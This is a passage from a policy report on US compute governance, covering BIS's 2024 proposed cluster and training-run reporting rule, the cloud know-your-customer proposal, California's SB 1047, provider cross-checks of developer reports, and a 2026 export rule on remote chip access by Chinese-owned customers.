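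The proposed rule is less clear about how far apart the buildings could be. The machines had to be "transitively connected by data center networking". Transitively means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, A and C count as connected even without a direct link. BIS did not define data centre networking, so a developer that trained one model across several distant sites could have argued that the long-distance links didn't qualify.

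BIS also specified how to count operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the rule counted this as two operations, as the industry does. Without that instruction, a firm might have halved its figures. The rule also excluded sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speeds on a manufacturer's datasheet. But it did not specify a precision, and developers train models at both 16-bit and 8-bit. A cluster at the threshold could therefore have about 100,000 H100s if measured at 16-bit, or about 50,000 if measured at 8-bit.

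The training and cluster thresholds partly covered each other's gaps. A firm that kept its cluster just below 10^20 operations per second and trained for longer would still have to report the run if it passed 10^26 operations. A cluster used only to answer customers' questions would never reach the training threshold, but its owner would have to report it if its network and peak speed were high enough. BIS also defined training to include fine-tuning, so developers would have had to include reinforcement learning done after the initial training.

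The rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. If the insurer's American cloud provider held its machines near Dublin through a branch, it would have had to report a large enough cluster there. An Irish subsidiary seems to fall outside the definition because it is a separate company under Irish law.

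It is also unclear whether a developer would have had to report a cluster it rented, because BIS did not define possession. As the owner, the cloud company would presumably have reported the machines, and the developer would have reported any training run above the threshold. BIS would then have had to work out which machines each run had used.

### How reporting would have worked

Firms would have emailed notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have covered "applicable activities" planned for the next six months, meaning a training run above the threshold, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster. BIS would then have sent the firm detailed questions.

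Under the proposed rule, a firm planning to take over a finished cluster in September 2025 would have had to report it in its 15 April notice at the latest, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the firm would have had until 31 May to reply. BIS could then have given it 14 days to complete any missing answers and 7 days to clarify others, with an extension if the firm asked for one. Officials could have had a full set of answers by about the end of June, more than two months before the firm took over the cluster.

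After filing a notice, a firm with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. If it filed on 15 April 2025, the last confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027. A firm that paused for a year between large projects would therefore have stayed in contact with BIS throughout.

The rule was less clear about clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who possessed one, but the activities listed in the rule all involved a change, such as buying or building. Under a literal reading of the rule, a firm could have built a cluster, added nothing to it, filed seven confirmations and stopped reporting while the cluster was still running. BIS said in its explanation of the rule that firms would keep reporting as long as they met the requirements, but that doesn't settle whether simply keeping a cluster met them.

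The order also demanded the location and total computing power of clusters, but BIS did not include either among the topics its follow-up questions had to cover. Those topics were training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-teaming results, and other matters of safety or national security. A cloud provider that only rented out machines would have had little to say about most of them. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added location and computing power, and it might have asked for them in the instructions it planned to send to firms.

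BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. That range is surprisingly wide for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers less than eight months earlier. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 firms is about 330 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter. It also said that the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so many of the early notices would probably have concerned clusters or planned training runs.

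### Why BIS used a defence law

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to report their clusters, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence. Section 705 also lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents have delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

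BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could greatly improve their products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, because it might decide to encourage more development if there were too few. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military products, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and whether an enemy could use them to make weapons.

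Section 705 lets the government inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, so BIS potentially had strong powers to check firms' answers. The proposed rule mainly provided for BIS to send back incomplete answers and ask for clarification, which would not necessarily expose an answer that was complete but false. It did not set out a programme of inspections or require an independent audit.

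According to Mayer Brown, companies that failed to comply could face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The risk of prison was probably a better deterrent than the fine, which would hardly have mattered to these companies. At the rent of $1.80 per chip per hour assumed in Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, 101,000 H100s cost about $10,000 every three minutes.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

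Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, challenged the use of the act at a budget hearing in June 2024. He told Raimondo that Congress had intended it for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo answered that defence now included AI, chips, data centres, satellites and drones as well as tanks and missiles.

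The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which reports the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), was not persuaded. It argues that the act exists to increase production when critical defence goods are in short supply, and that the reporting duty neither increased AI production nor responded to a shortage. It says only Congress could authorise Commerce to impose such a duty. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, similarly argues that demands for information have little to do with the act's traditional goals, such as boosting production and stockpiling.

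The claim about wartime is the weakest of these. The act's definition of national defence includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act outside war. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The power to study industry also does not depend on a shortage, since the government may need a study to find out whether there is one.

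The critics have a better case against the demand for safety tests. A study of industrial capacity normally measures what companies can produce, while this rule would have required developers to hand over red-teaming results whenever they had a relevant project. BIS connected the two by arguing that the armed forces can't use unreliable models. But White House adviser Ben Buchanan gave a broader reason, which sounds more like product regulation than defence planning. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) quotes him as saying that officials wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them to the public.

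The duty to report clusters fits the act better. Studies of industrial capacity ordinarily cover such things as how many American companies have the machines to build advanced AI, where those machines are and how much they can do. A rule limited to clusters would probably have been easier to defend, although critics could still have objected to making the study permanent.

### Secrecy, thresholds and later controls

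BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a complete set of responses could have learned where the largest American clusters were, how developers protected their models and which dangerous abilities testers had found.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had to treat all survey answers as confidential under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 702.3*. When BIS first proposed its confidentiality regulations, it explained that its under secretary could allow disclosure only after finding that secrecy was contrary to the interest of national defence, and that anyone who wilfully broke the ban on disclosure could face criminal penalties. These rules deter leaks by officials but do little to stop hackers. In its 2024 proposal, BIS planned to collect the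 initial notices by email and had not yet decided how firms would submit the more sensitive answers.

BIS also asked for comments on the thresholds. Fixed numbers go out of date as chips and training methods improve. The order called for the numbers to be updated over time, and BIS said that raising them could limit how many firms had to report. But the proposed rule wrote the thresholds into the regulations, so each update would probably have required another round of rule-making, which could easily take longer than the few months in which a new training method spreads.

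Companies also had to consider that their answers might help the government justify restrictions on their clusters. The rule only required reporting and did not let BIS block a training run or close a cluster, but Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later policy, possibly including further licensing controls on AI.

### What the survey found

The main public account of the results is a single sentence in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It confirms that companies had told the department about their red-teaming results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters capable of such training. The department gave no names, numbers or locations, and did not say whether it had verified any of the answers.

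This shows that some companies replied and that at least some of them reported clusters. It doesn't show whether any of those clusters exceeded 10^20 operations per second, because the department described them only as "large" and capable of training powerful models. The estimate of zero to 15 companies, published seven weeks earlier, doesn't show this either. Confidentiality protected the companies, but it also kept outsiders from checking the answers against satellite images or company announcements, so the public has almost no evidence of whether the survey worked.

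### After the order's revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). A letter to Congress in March confirmed the revocation (White House, 2025). The revocation ended Commerce's instructions to collect information about clusters but did not change the Defense Production Act, so BIS could in principle have sent out another survey.

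The proposed rule would have become section 702.7 of the federal regulations on trade. As of 10 June 2026, Part 702 ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations (*§ 702.6 Definitions*). BIS appears not to have formally withdrawn the proposal, and seems to have let it lapse. A proposed rule has no legal force, and an agency can leave one unfinished.

The department's regulatory plans add little evidence. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 financial year lists three priorities for BIS, and cluster reporting is not among them. But the department had also left it out of the previous year's priorities, soon after proposing the rule. The newer plan does include the formal repeal of another Biden-era measure, a January 2025 export rule on AI chips that BIS had already stopped enforcing. Unlike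 the reporting rule, that one had been issued in final form.

The Defense Production Act has since become less dependable. Most of its powers expired on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress extended the act in November to 30 January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports, and in December to 30 September 2026. The survey power is not among the permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act by five years. BIS could order a new survey in December 2026 only if Congress renewed the survey power beyond September.

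No general duty to report large clusters appears to have replaced the one in Biden's order. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review is voluntary and that models qualify based on their cyber capabilities. None of the federal agency tasks listed in the report involves collecting reports on clusters. The report also warns that holding sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, a risk that BIS's reporting scheme would also have carried.

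Two bills that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, unveiled in July 2026 would make some disclosure compulsory. Under the Secure AI Act, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release and enter it in a public registry. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill defines these models by what they can do rather than by a fixed compute threshold. This avoids relying on a threshold that becomes outdated, but officials would learn of a new model later than they would from a report on a planned cluster.

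Warner's other bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, comes closer to the old duty. Any data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts would have to report its electricity and water use, whether or not it ran AI. A cluster of 101,000 H100s would qualify, since at 700 watts each the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. King & Spalding's list of the required disclosures does not include the number of chips or their computing power. But the government would publish the reports every year, so outsiders could check them, which they could not do with the 2024 survey. The fine for knowingly failing to report could reach $100,000 a day, ten times the maximum under the BIS rule. In July, King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

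## Cloud providers reporting on their customers

The 2024 survey and the proposed cluster rule relied on firms to report their own machines and models. Governments can also ask cloud providers, which have to track each customer's chips and hours for billing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for this approach. It compares cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and help stop illicit payments. Few companies can supply the computing for a leading AI model, so a regulator would have few intermediaries to supervise. In 2024 the US government proposed a rule of this kind and California's legislature passed another, but neither took effect.

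### The US proposal of January 2024

The Department of Commerce published the federal proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024, three days after issuing its survey of AI developers. The proposal combined two presidential orders. Order 13984, from January 2021, was about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. A rented server also gives them a domestic internet address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks, as The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains. Biden's Order 14110 added reporting on foreign customers who train large AI models.

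Every American company that rents out computing would have needed a customer identification programme, a written procedure for establishing who its foreign customers are. The requirement had no minimum size and covered free trials. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to collect and verify a foreign customer's name, address, and payment and contact details. It would also have needed the names of the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would have logged the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, and kept its records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

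If the insurer is a European company that signed with the American provider, all of this would have applied to it. If it signed with the provider's Irish subsidiary, this is less clear, because BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a US provider, but a subsidiary that resold its parent's services might have counted as a foreign reseller. In either case, the required identification file would not have included the number of chips.

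The provider would have kept most of the files, which law enforcement could have requested. Commerce would have received an annual certificate describing how the provider checks identities and detects large training runs, how many customers it has, which foreign companies resell its services and how many foreign accounts it has failed to verify. The department could also have required the provider to hand over its written programme within ten days, assessed the provider's compliance and requested an audit. These checks covered the provider's procedures, so a provider could have passed them without Commerce learning what a particular customer did with the provider's chips. The cluster rule that BIS proposed later that year included no comparable checks.

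US providers would in effect have supervised their foreign resellers on the government's behalf. They would have had to make sure that each reseller had its own programme, and to end the relationship within 30 days if they knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem.

### Reports on training runs

A separate duty covered any transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities. BIS did not set a numerical threshold for "large", but planned to publish technical conditions later and said they might include an amount of training compute.

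The provider had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of having "knowledge" of it. Knowledge included being aware that a transaction was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by choosing not to find out. A foreign reseller would have reported to its US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, gives four examples. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the credits will pay for a large training run. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in a third company's building. The company training the model has to report, but the building's owner does not.

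Each report would have identified the customer and its ultimate owner, and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and, apparently, the model of chip. Officials could have worked out the number of chips, which the report would not have given. For example, a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days on H100s, at 40% utilisation, needs about 49,000 chips.

The report also had to describe how the customer protected its model's weights and list any serious security breaches in the past four years. A company that only rents out machines wouldn't normally know either, so it would have had to ask the customer and pass on what the customer said about itself.

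The penalties were much heavier than the $10,000 fine under the cluster rule. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run that cost $126 million in rent, the maximum would be $252 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of $1 million or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Objections and what became of the proposal

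The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer requirements costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to revise or rescind Order 13984. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of covered services had no coherent scope and that the standards for a compliant programme were too vague. In an earlier consultation in 2021, some respondents warned that capable hackers would evade identity checks and that honest foreign customers might move to non-American providers.

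These are good arguments against checking everyone who opens a trial account, but they are weaker for customers who rent tens of thousands of chips, because there are few enough of them for a provider to investigate each one properly. Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to this group.

Reporting on customers also raises privacy problems. European data protection law mainly protects people rather than companies, so information about corporate customers is easier to share, but the law still covers information about the people who ultimately own them. The EU's highest court has also struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer is from an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government, which could then exchange some of the information with the US government.

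BIS accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. He did not revoke Order 13984, the basis for customer identification, which he had signed on the last full day of his first term. AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, still lists the rule as proposed, and the rule is not among the three BIS actions in the Department of Commerce's priorities for the 2026 financial year. The proposal has therefore created no duties for cloud companies. However, a narrower export rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

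### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was mainly a bill about the safety of large AI models, but one section applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. It covered clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, close to the thresholds in Biden's order.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator then had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep records of its checks for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's computing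 promptly.

SB 1047 covered American customers as well as foreign ones, and it exempted the many small customers that the federal proposal would have included. An operator could tell from its customers' orders when one might qualify, without knowing what that customer was training. But the bill did not specify what period of use to assume. The insurer's 256 chips are "sufficient" for 10^26 operations if it keeps them for 31 years, so operators would have had to choose a realistic period themselves.

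The attorney general would have received records only on request, so the state would not have had a running list of large customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, puts duties on developers and does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

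### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used which machines, in case investigators need it after an accident or a crime. As verifiers, they check whether a customer's statements match what they can observe. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

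They treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. A provider could keep most records to itself and release them only under a legal order, but report very large training runs automatically. It could also compare a developer's declaration with its own records and contact the regulator only if the two didn't match. This would protect customers' secrets better than sending everything to the government, but the regulator would depend on the provider to recognise a mismatch and report it.

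The federal proposal would have given providers some power to enforce rules, since Commerce could have ordered them to refuse or restrict accounts linked to malicious hacking. SB 1047's shutdown requirement went further in one respect, because it applied to any customer using enough computing power. Verification, which depends on what a provider can see, was the least developed role in both schemes.

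### What a provider can and cannot see

The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found from privacy policies, published research and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, times and places of access | Yes | Who the customer is, unless the details are false |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
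| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually | Which machines worked together, and roughly how hard |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| The customer's data, code and training settings | Normally no | What the model learned from and how it works |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify. A provider can use them to calculate a theoretical total of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, assumed utilisation and running time. In an example from Heim and colleagues, 60,000 H100s running at 34% utilisation reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, though at the realistic 16-bit speed about 38,000 would be enough. Measurements from the chips replace the assumed utilisation with an observed one, but they still don't show how much of the work belonged to a single training run.

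Network traffic helps distinguish training a model from serving it to customers. In a large training run typical of 2024, tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A model serving customers has to receive requests and send back answers. The distinction has probably become less clear since 2024, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many answers as part of its training.

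In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software using only such technical measurements identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job was using. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial data centre's. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough in practice. If a provider checked 2,000 large jobs, of which 10 were reportable training runs, and its software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs along with about 100 other jobs. Someone would have to investigate every flagged job before accusing a customer of anything.

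None of these records shows what the work is for. One run could produce a translation tool and another, with an identical bill and network traffic, a model that is good at hacking. The provider can ask the customer, but the answer is another self-report. The provider's contracts generally forbid it from looking at the customer's data and code unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or maintenance requires it.

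Confidential computing might eventually offer a way around this. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can certify a fact about a job, such as whether the developer ran a certain safety test, without revealing the rest. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use.

### When two reports disagree

The two US proposals of 2024 would rarely have produced two reports on the same training run, because American developers would have reported their own runs and cloud companies would have reported only those of foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommend requiring cloud companies to report on domestic developers too, partly so that the government can compare those reports with the developers' own.

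Suppose a regulator receives reports from both a developer and its cloud provider. The developer reports that its largest training run of the quarter was well below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the provider reports everything the developer rented.

| | Developer's report | Provider's report |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Days | 60 | 90 |
| Chip-hours | 23 million | 86 million |
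| Operations at 40% utilisation | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Both reports could be true, because the developer described one run and the provider described all the machines. The other 63 million chip-hours might have gone to experiments, smaller runs or answering customers' questions, or the chips might have been idle. The developer might also have understated its run. Different methods of counting operations can't fully explain the gap, because the chip-hours differ too.

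The regulator next asks the provider for the measured utilisation. At full speed, the rented chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If average utilisation was below 32%, they performed fewer than 10^26 in total, so no single run on these machines could have crossed the threshold.

Suppose utilisation was in fact 38%, for a total of 1.17 × 10^26 operations. A single run could then have crossed the threshold only if it accounted for at least 85% of the work. If network records show that a quarter of the chips, at the same utilisation as the others, spent the whole period answering outside requests, the rest performed about 8.8 × 10^25 operations and the developer is again below the threshold. If all 40,000 chips exchanged data with each other for 90 days and had little contact with the internet, the more likely explanation is a run more than three times the reported size. This wouldn't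 prove it, because the developer might have trained several models one after another, but the regulator would have good grounds to demand the training logs.

A developer may also report more computation than its provider's machines could have performed. If the developer reports a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the machines could have performed only 6 × 10^25, the developer probably did the rest elsewhere. The regulator can then look for a second provider or for machines the developer owns.

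### Rivals, multiple providers and firms with their own machines

Cross-checking works best when the provider has no stake in the customer's success or failure, but many providers do. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Other providers compete with their customers. Anthropic rents xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, so a reporting duty on providers would make xAI report on a competitor. Detailed measurements of chip activity and network traffic could reveal how a customer trains its models, so a rule would need to limit which of the provider's staff may see these measurements and how they may use them.

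When a developer uses several providers, each one sees only part of the work. If two providers each supply 6 × 10^25 operations to the same run, the total exceeds 10^26, but neither would report it under a rule that applied a 10^26 threshold to each provider separately. Regulators could set a lower reporting threshold and add up the reports, provided that all providers identify customers in the same way, including the ultimate parent company. Providers could also compare records directly, but exchanging customer information with competitors may violate antitrust law.

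Heim and colleagues think deliberately splitting a training run across providers would be difficult. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer training the next one would need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. Expecting tenfold growth was reasonable in early 2024, but GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The argument also weakens as a fixed threshold ages and developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

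When a developer owns its computers, no separate provider can report on its use of them. Reports from providers would cover most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, since they rent nearly all of it, but Google would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. For companies that run their own computers, they suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the largest operators. They also suggest a registry of chip sales and transfers, so that a regulator could compare the number of chips a company reports with the number it has bought.

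## The 2026 US rule on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies

The US government proposed customer reports in January 2024 but never made them compulsory. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US export rule has required data centres in other countries to find out who owns their customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from the bureau before advanced chips may serve certain customers or go to certain countries. Firms need the ownership information mainly to work out whether they have to apply. The rule does not appear to give BIS a general register of clusters or customers, and only one part of it requires regular reports.

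The rule has two main licence requirements. One applies worldwide, to chips in any data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" one, which takes effect before public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the text. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", but it covers familiar chips such as the H100.

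### Renting as well as buying

BIS concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Export rules therefore didn't stop a data centre from renting chips to a customer who would have needed a licence to buy them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rules on physical shipments were much stricter. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) notes that BIS repeated this in May 2026, after the partial withdrawal of a later rule had left some doubt. In October 2026, a supplier needed a licence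 to ship 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but nobody needed one for the subsidiary to rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian company.

The new rule closes most of this gap by attaching the licence requirement to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, when it sells the chips, that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to such customers. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs the licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Small rentals still don't require a licence, so BIS has kept part of its old position on cloud computing.

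"Knowledge" has as broad a meaning in this rule as in the January 2024 proposal, so a supplier that sells 2,000 chips to a new data centre with a single Chinese-owned tenant can't protect itself by not asking about tenants.

BIS will consider licence applications under the worldwide requirement case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. BIS also still licenses some sales to China itself. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews certain of those sales.

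### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Computing counts as significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the export-control scores of all the chips. The SXM version of the H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The plug-in version of the H100 is slower and scores about 12,100, so the limit is about 990 chips. The older A100 scores 4,992, so its limit is about 2,400. An operator therefore needs to know the exact version of each chip as well as how many it has.

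At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. The threshold in the cluster rule proposed in 2024 was about 133 times higher, at 10^20, because BIS wanted to find the few companies able to build the largest models. The 2026 rule is meant to limit what particular customers can do, so its threshold has to be low enough to restrict an ordinary Chinese AI company. An American developer can rent 100,000 H100s in Ireland without triggering either licence requirement.

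A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading developers but still useful. At 40% utilisation, it would take more than ten years to do a training run of 10^26 operations. But it could train a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens in about 104 days. It could also run finished models for many users. BIS says it wants to control computing at a level that can be used for either training or running models.

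Clusters of this size are also easy to overlook. At 700 watts each, 760 H100s draw about half a megawatt, so they could fit in one room of a large commercial data centre. Renting them at $1.80 per chip per hour would cost about $12 million a year, which would hardly make the tenant stand out among a large cloud provider's customers.

TPP measures computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are rented. A Chinese-owned company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week is therefore far above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it, even though it gets about 18 times as much computing.

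### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 256 H100s at each of three sites. The chips at each site total about 4 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the operator runs the three sites as one system, the 768 chips total 12.1 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If the chips were the plug-in version of the H100, they would total 9.3 million TPP and the operator would not need a licence.

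The definition fits large cloud companies, which routinely move customers' work between buildings. This may be a problem for them, because a customer with 100 chips in one building may be able to draw on thousands elsewhere. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider putting customers with Chinese parent companies on separate machines.

It is less clear how the rule treats a customer that rents from unconnected companies. Ten providers could each supply 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, and each would be below the threshold, though the customer would have 7,000 chips in all. If the customer connected the sites itself and trained one model across them, they would arguably have become linked. But the operators might not know about one another, and it is hard to see how they could apply for a licence because of a connection they were unaware of.

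### Recommender systems and existing customers

The worldwide requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also spares Chinese retailers and social media companies that have foreign customers and need computers near those customers.

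The exemption depends entirely on what the customer does with the machines, which the operator normally can't see. A Chinese-owned retailer could rent 5,000 H100s for product recommendations and use half of them at night to train a language model. The operator would have to rely mostly on the contract and what the customer said.

Data centres that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They must hold the licence by then, so an operator that applies in February may be too late. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". For an operator that needs new chips every year or two, losing access to American hardware could be a more serious threat than a fine.

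### Why ownership and location matter more than the chip count

The table shows whether the rule requires a licence in six situations. In each, a single customer rents all the chips in a data centre with 1,000 H100s, which together score 15.8 million TPP.

| Company receiving the chips | Site | Customer and use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | Malaysia | Irish insurer, reading claims | Yes, because of the country |
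| American | Malaysia | Irish insurer, reading claims | No, but the supplier has to report |
| American | Malaysia | Singapore firm with a Chinese parent, training a language model | Yes, because of the customer |
| Irish | Ireland | Irish insurer, reading claims | No |
| Irish | Ireland | Singapore firm with a Chinese parent, training a language model | Yes, because of the customer |
| Irish | Ireland | Singapore firm with a Chinese parent, recommending products | No |

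An operator filling in a form about hardware alone would give the same answer in all six cases. Even with a hundred times as many chips, nobody in the fourth case would need a licence. The number of chips matters only once the operator has established that the customer has a parent in a restricted country, and then only to determine whether the customer's share is above about 760.

Ownership is also the hardest of these facts to establish. In the example, the operator's contract is with a company in Singapore, which might belong to a Cayman Islands holding company that in turn belongs to a company in Shenzhen. The licence requirement depends on the ultimate parent, here the Shenzhen company. The operator can look up the Singapore company in a public register, but some jurisdictions don't publish shareholders' names, so it may have to ask the customer and request documents.

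The rule also covers indirect access. If the Irish operator rents its chips to a reseller in Bangkok, it has to consider who the reseller's customers are. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says that a data centre's customer relationships and ownership records may now matter as much for export compliance as the hardware's destination.

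Some companies with strong ties to China may still pass the test. A start-up founded in Beijing could move its headquarters to Singapore and still be owned by its founders, with no parent company. It would then have neither its headquarters nor an ultimate parent in China, unless officials decided that the move existed only on paper.

### What firms have to find out, keep and report

BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. The due diligence has to cover "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, which is wider than the test for a licence. If a Chinese fund owns 20% of a Korean company, the company's ultimate parent is probably not Chinese, but a careful operator would still have to find the fund's stake and decide whether it amounted to control. The January 2024 proposal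 on cloud customers set an ownership cut-off of 25%, but BIS's summary of the new duty doesn't mention a cut-off.

To apply the rule, a data centre operator needs at least the following facts about a customer:

- where its headquarters and ultimate parent are, and who else owns or controls it
- which chips it can use, and how many, at the site and any linked sites
- whether it resells the computing, and to whom
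- whether it uses the chips for anything other than a commercial recommender system

The chip supplier needs much the same information about the data centre's planned customers, and also needs to know which country the chips will end up in. Neither licence requirement depends on a firm's storage capacity or MLOps platform.

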